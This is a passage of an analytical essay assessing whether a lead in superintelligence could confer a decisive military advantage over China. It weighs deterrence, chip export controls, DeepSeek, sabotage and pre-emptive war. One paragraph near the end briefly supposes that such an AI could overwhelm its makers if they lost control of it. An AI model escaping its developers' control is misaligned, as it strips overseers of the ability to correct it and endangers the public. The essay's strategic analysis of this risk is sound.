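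AI is therefore probably speeding up research in at least one leading company, though by much less than the tenfold speedup that Aschenbrenner's prediction of a century of progress in a decade requires. The evidence is less informative about whether a small lead becomes a large one, because METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past. If rivals are speeding up as well, Anthropic's lead need not grow.

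### From faster research to military power

Aschenbrenner's analogy with Iraq depends on the rival being about as helpless as Iraq was. Iraq had bought most of its advanced weapons abroad, and it could not develop defenses against stealth aircraft and guided bombs in the few months before the coalition attacked. China designs and builds its own weapons on a vast scale. The leader would need a larger lead over China than the coalition had over Iraq to have the same effect, or would have to act sooner.

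In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that better decisions would be enough, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so no strategy reliably beats them. When Germany defeated France in 1940, it gambled that the Allies would be slow to notice its advance through the Ardennes. An AGI might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense", since dispersed and well-hidden defenders are hard to defeat by cleverness.

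Many of the imagined "wonder-weapons" depend on speed, such as drone swarms that might overwhelm defenders before any human could react. Weisiger replies that a weapon giving one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. In Ukraine, both armies answered drones with electronic jamming and simple nets. An army that relied on AI would lose equipment constantly, so it could fight only as fast as its factories could replace its losses.

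These are good objections to the claim that an AGI directing something like today's forces would be decisive. They are weaker against Aschenbrenner's argument, because he expects superintelligence to invent new weapons and run the factories that make them. Still, factories are hard to hide, and building them would use up some of the leader's head start.

Cyberattack is the main exception, since software does not have to be manufactured. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development, depicts officials asking whether a six-month lead could render an opponent "blind and defenseless". Weisiger agrees that cyberattack is the field where AGI is most likely to outperform people, but argues that it would have no reliable way into systems that are cut off from outside networks. Such systems can still be breached, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant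 around 2010, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. But Stuxnet took years to prepare and damaged one plant, whereas a decisive attack would have to disable most of a country's forces at about the same moment and keep them disabled.

The security scholar Jon Lindsay, who quotes that scenario, rejects the whole line of thought. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, a forecast that has become harder to defend as AI has taken on longer and more difficult work. He argues more convincingly that sensors and weapons can operate automatically, but someone still has to judge what a war is for and what is worth risking. That need for judgment would not stop AI from winning battles, but it does mean that a government could not hand a machine the decision to attack a nuclear power and expect a technical answer.

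### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A rival with nuclear weapons can respond without matching the leader's AI if it keeps some of its existing weapons safe and able to reach their targets. This is the hardest test of the claim that a rival could not respond in time.

Aschenbrenner describes several ways in which superintelligence might defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Weisiger answers that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, that launching them is easier than stopping them, and that even one getting through could do intolerable damage. That is a fair account of the present, but Aschenbrenner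 claims that superintelligence would change it. Neither calculates how well a future sensor could track a submarine, so they disagree largely about who bears the burden of proof.

The leader would have to succeed almost completely. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has six submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and that the leader has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine before it fires and a 99 per cent chance for each launcher. If these chances are independent, the leader has about a 74 per cent chance of destroying all six submarines (0.95⁶) and about a 61 per cent chance of destroying all 50 launchers (0.99⁵⁰). The chance of destroying everything is only about 44 per cent.

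Believers in a decisive advantage can reply that the chances would not be independent. A sensor that made the sea transparent would expose every submarine, and Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of remotely deactivating all nuclear weapons at once. Such an attack would mostly succeed or fail as a whole. But the leader would be risking its cities on a method it had never tried against the real target. York's complaint about missile defence tests applies too, because the leader could rehearse only against its own submarines and its guesses about the enemy's.

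Missile defence could intercept the missiles that survived a first strike, but it would have to be nearly perfect. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. By those figures three got through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. If a missile's booster burns out before any orbiting interceptor can reach it, even thousands of interceptors per missile could not catch it. Nor would interceptors stop a weapon such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, which never enters space.

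A nuclear-armed rival could also respond very quickly. If it believed it was about to lose its deterrent, it could put more submarines to sea within days, or adopt a policy of launch on warning and be ready to fire within minutes. The leader would have to keep its preparations secret until the attack was nearly over. It might manage this with a covert cyberattack or drone operation, but not with a visible build-up of interceptors.

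### Using the interval

The last premise is that the leader would act to keep its lead. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the winner's monopoly as lasting for "near infinity" and concludes that mutual deterrence would dissolve. A monopoly would last that long only if the winner acted to preserve it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its own when it alone had atomic weapons.

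Aschenbrenner would prefer that the United States offer China a deal rather than fight it. Once it was clear that the United States would win the race to superintelligence, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the technology's peaceful benefits. In exchange, China would accept a regime of nonproliferation and safety rules. He thinks China would agree because it would have no better option. But China could not enforce the promise of non-interference after losing its deterrent. Chinese leaders who saw such an offer coming would have reason to act while they still could, and Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to strike first.

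Military superiority also does not guarantee political control. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Preventing a rival country from ever building superintelligence might be easier than governing that country, but the leader would still need inspectors or another way to watch every large computing site there for as long as the ban lasted.

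The leader may also want to use its lead to make its AI safe. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the United States to have a lead partly so that it can slow down and work on safety, and Aschenbrenner suggests that the slowdown might last six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country that was seven months ahead and slowed down for six would have one month left to disarm or bind its rival.

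## How rivals could respond, and what critics of an AI race conclude

Ann Finkbeiner, who traced York's phrase to 1969, also applied it to AI. She wrote on The Last Word on Nothing that China announced in 2017 that it would lead the world in AI by 2030, and that in 2022 the United States restricted exports of the advanced chips AI needs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then released a model that she judged at least as good as its American counterparts. By her figures, DeepSeek used 2,048 older Nvidia chips and spent $5.6 million, while the American company Meta used 16,000 new chips and spent $60 million on a model. She concluded that the export controls had not been the last move, because Chinese engineers made up for weaker chips with better software. Other critics of an AI race make related points, generally without using York's phrase.

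### DeepSeek and the chip controls

The cost comparison understates what DeepSeek spent. Ball (2025) explains in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that the company's figure of about $5.5 million covers only the marginal cost of training v3, the language model on which it built the more capable r1. The figure excludes the chips, the data centre and the staff, and DeepSeek did not disclose what r1 itself cost.

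DeepSeek's chips were also better than Finkbeiner's account suggests. Nvidia, an American company, made a countermove to the 2022 limits by designing these chips to fall just inside them. The chips performed almost as well as those the US government meant to keep out of China. The government closed this loophole in 2023. Ball also thinks DeepSeek probably trained v3 on the output of OpenAI's models, since v3's responses often identified it as one of them.

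Even so, DeepSeek's r1 is a good example of how quickly a rival can catch up. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and many observers assumed foreign competitors were years behind. DeepSeek matched it in January 2025. The underlying method was fairly simple, and Ball writes that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized".

He still defends the controls because their purpose is to limit China's total computing power, and he thinks they were never likely to stop one Chinese company from building one good model. Economic and military benefits come from running AI for millions of users, and a country short of chips can do less of that, however good its best model is.

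Whether American officials committed the fallacy therefore depends on what they expected. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the policy came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Officials committed the fallacy if they thought the controls would keep every Chinese company away from the frontier, but not if they only expected them to keep China short of computing power for some years. DeepSeek's success is little evidence against that more modest expectation.

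### Copying and catching up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how fast others can follow the leaders. By mid-2026 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, according to *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026).

Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade and secret American algorithms to become a lasting advantage. The scorecard grades eight of his main predictions and marks only this one wrong. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, also found that Aschenbrenner failed to predict the success of open models and China's capacity to innovate independently, though he was right that competition would intensify and about most of the details, including Chinese chips and espionage. Both assessments relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for research.

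The "wrong" grade is open to dispute. The best models are still proprietary, which fits a narrow reading of Aschenbrenner's prediction, and one commenter on the scorecard argued that open models were too far behind to make an arms race less urgent. The reply was that secrecy "buys time, not denial" if a nearly equal model can be downloaded a few months later. That is a fair criticism of Aschenbrenner's forecast, but it weakens his argument about decisive advantage less, because that argument depends only on having enough time to act.

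The gap between public models may also understate the real lead. Ball notes that when DeepSeek matched o1, OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, but not released it. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months before releasing it, and a rival matches it three months after the release, the rival is nine months behind, unless it also has a better unreleased model. An unreleased model is also harder to copy, because outsiders cannot train their own models on its answers.

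A rival that fell behind could still steal the leader's AI model. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that define it, could let a rival close much of the gap at little cost. They note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

A shortage of chips would slow the follower, and theft could not fully make up for it. Ball thought in January 2025 that the gap between American and Chinese AI could widen again as Nvidia's newer chips spread, because future reasoning models would need far more computing power to run and Chinese companies would struggle to get as many chips. If so, export controls would lengthen China's response time, as the case for decisive advantage requires. But the controls would have to keep working, and China has a strong reason to build its own chips in the meantime.

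### Sabotage

A rival that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader from finishing. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that this would become normal among great powers, and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises their argument that states will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and will prevent it by force. They could launch cyberattacks on the rival's AI data centres, or physically attack the computing and energy infrastructure that training requires. Knowing this, each state would hesitate to bid for dominance.

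The scheme depends on detection. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, because other countries could watch its construction sites, energy use, supply chains and researchers. They add that hiding one may become easier if developers learn to spread training over many sites or need much less computing power. Seeing a data centre also reveals little about what the AI inside it can do. If the decisive progress came from better algorithms running on existing chips, there might be no new facilities to detect.

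Timing is at least as difficult. A state that attacks early may be bombing ordinary commercial data centres and risking a war over a system that nobody would have managed to build, but if it waits for clear evidence, the intelligence explosion may already be over. Cyberattacks on well-defended targets also need long preparation, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran did. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* considers the reverse case, where the United States sabotages a Chinese project, and points out that China has more and better-educated technical staff than Iran. An American project would presumably be a hard target too.

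The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* doubts that deterrence can work at all in a winner-takes-all race, because states will accept a high chance of catastrophe rather than certain defeat. This objection is stronger against threats of punishment than against sabotage. A government may well risk disaster to win, but it has less reason to spend a fortune on a project that its rivals can reliably sabotage. But nobody knows how reliable the sabotage would be, and a government that thought its data centres were safe would not be deterred.

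### Pre-emptive war

Katzke and Futerman extend this reasoning to war. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions that advocates of a race need: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They aim to show that anyone who accepts both assumptions should oppose the race.

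Critics of an AI race argue that AI would give a state a decisive advantage only if its military capability jumped very quickly, since other states could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards it could no longer deter anyone. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. The rival might prefer that terrible gamble to permanent defeat.

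Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger, and reject them all:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race against it.
- The United States might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project of this size.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that the United States would lose the safety margin its lead was supposed to provide.

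Espionage does not solve the problem, because the United States loses its lead if China can steal the technology, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

A country that got through all this would still face dangers at home. An AI able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its makers if they lost control of it, and very rapid progress would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

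Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, in which a country does best if both sides hold back and arms only because it fears that the other side will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where a country does best by arming alone. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each country if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and 2 to a country that races alone while the other gets 0.

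The trust each country needs can be calculated from these payoffs. If the chance that the other country holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, because the worse the race would be, the less trust each side needs. But they chose the payoffs for illustration, and a government that thought it could win safely would put a much higher value on racing alone.

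They also accept that distrust can lead countries to abandon restraint. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it.

The weakest step is the pre-emptive attack. Mateusz notes that the United States did not strike Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when each was building a nuclear threat. A state about to lose its deterrent would have a stronger motive than the United States had then, but it would also be attacking a country that could destroy it in return. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict. That shows people readily reason this way, though players in a game risk nothing by acting on it.

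### Whether the advantage can be both illusory and dangerous

York's objection seems to conflict with Katzke and Futerman's. York denied that anyone had shown the new weapon would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would be decisive and infer that racing for it is dangerous, since a rival who believes this has the strongest reason to strike first. A critic cannot consistently claim both that superintelligence would be decisive and that it would not be.

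But a critic can consistently say that the advantage is probably not decisive and that the race would be even more dangerous if it were. Mateusz argues for the first claim. If a decisive advantage is out of reach, the United States and China may end up in something like the Cold War, with proxy wars, displays of force and more destructive weapons on both sides.

The danger of a first strike also depends on what the rival believes, and the rival may be wrong. York made the same point about Safeguard when he said Soviet planners would have to assume it worked. China could start a war to stop an American superintelligence that would never have been decisive, or that the Americans would never have managed to build.

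A successful pre-emptive attack would also be an effective response in York's sense. Katzke and Futerman grant that a finished superintelligence would be decisive, but not that rivals would let anyone finish it. So although they set out to accept the case for decisive advantage, their argument gives a reason to doubt the premise that the rival cannot respond in time.

Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long written about advanced technologies, combines both lines of thought in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. He argues that no state can be justifiably confident of winning, because nobody knows which capabilities will come next, how well they will work in a real war, what countermeasures they will meet or what the other side already has. In an operation known as Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers had access to critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered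 in 2023, so sabotage may be easier than the example of Stuxnet suggests.

Drexler concedes that one side could eventually become far stronger, and that it might become clear which one. He thinks that moment would be especially dangerous. The losing side might, for example, explode a nuclear weapon high above the sea near the enemy's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the retaliation would be no more severe. On this view, some uncertainty about who is winning helps keep the peace.

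Drexler argues persuasively against staking everything on victory, but he does not show that a state should stop competing, because a state that is unsure of winning must also consider that its rival might win. He does not ask for an immediate halt, but suggests that states start with modest cooperation on verification and safety standards, and later use AI's productive power to build mainly defensive weapons.

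### Whether talk of a race creates one

Other critics doubt that China is racing for superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the contest is not a race and is not worth running. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions whether there is a finish line that gives the first country across it a permanent advantage.

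The congressional commission that called for a new Manhattan Project cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI for the sake of dominance. Mateusz objects to the commission's proposal that if China is not racing, an American crash programme could provoke it to start. The evidence Mateusz found suggested that the Communist Party was more interested in particular applications of AI.

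Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, make a similar charge against Aschenbrenner, arguing that his essays help create the race they describe. In their view, once a government sees a technology as a matter of national survival, it will take extraordinary measures to win and stop seriously considering restraint. It may also keep racing when it has no real competitor, as the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed. They also argue that if AGI is so expensive that only a government project can build it soon, a government can delay the danger by not launching one.

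Later events have weakened that last argument. The scorecard of June 2026 found that investment in AI had exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections, although the US government had launched no such project and private companies were paying for the race themselves.

The evidence on whether China is racing toward AGI is mixed. A commenter on Harris's assessment pointed out that Chinese spending on AI seemed tiny next to American spending, and that Beijing had discouraged imports of Nvidia chips to help its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI to decide its future within a few years would be unlikely to act this way. Evidence on the other side includes an engineer's conviction for stealing Google's chip secrets and the smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of chips. These facts establish serious competition, but they do not show that Chinese leaders are seeking a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's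 essays cannot have caused all of the competition, since China set its goal of leading in AI seven years before he wrote them.

### Whether a temporary lead is worth having

Being ahead may be better even if nobody can win for good. Ball compares computing power to energy, in that having more almost never hurts. A country with more computing power can run more AI in its factories, laboratories and armed forces, and it keeps these benefits when a rival builds an equally good model. Mateusz concedes that a lead short of decisive might give the United States more bargaining power or a better chance of winning a war. A lead could also allow more time for safety work, as Situational Awareness argues.

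This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the fallacy of the last move that leads are worthless. But it justifies less than the original argument did. A country might reasonably accept a serious risk of war to avoid permanent subjection, but not for a temporary nine-month lead. Mateusz also complains that advocates of a race rarely explain what the United States would do with a limited lead. It could not simply dictate terms, and it has usually been unwilling to start a major war to keep a rival from catching up.

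Katzke and Futerman do not object to leading in AI generally. They think a country can seek a broad technological advantage without trying to build superintelligence. They also think an agreement could ban superintelligence projects while leaving ordinary AI alone, because those projects would look different from civilian work. That distinction has become harder to draw, because the American companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public and use their existing models to help build the next ones.
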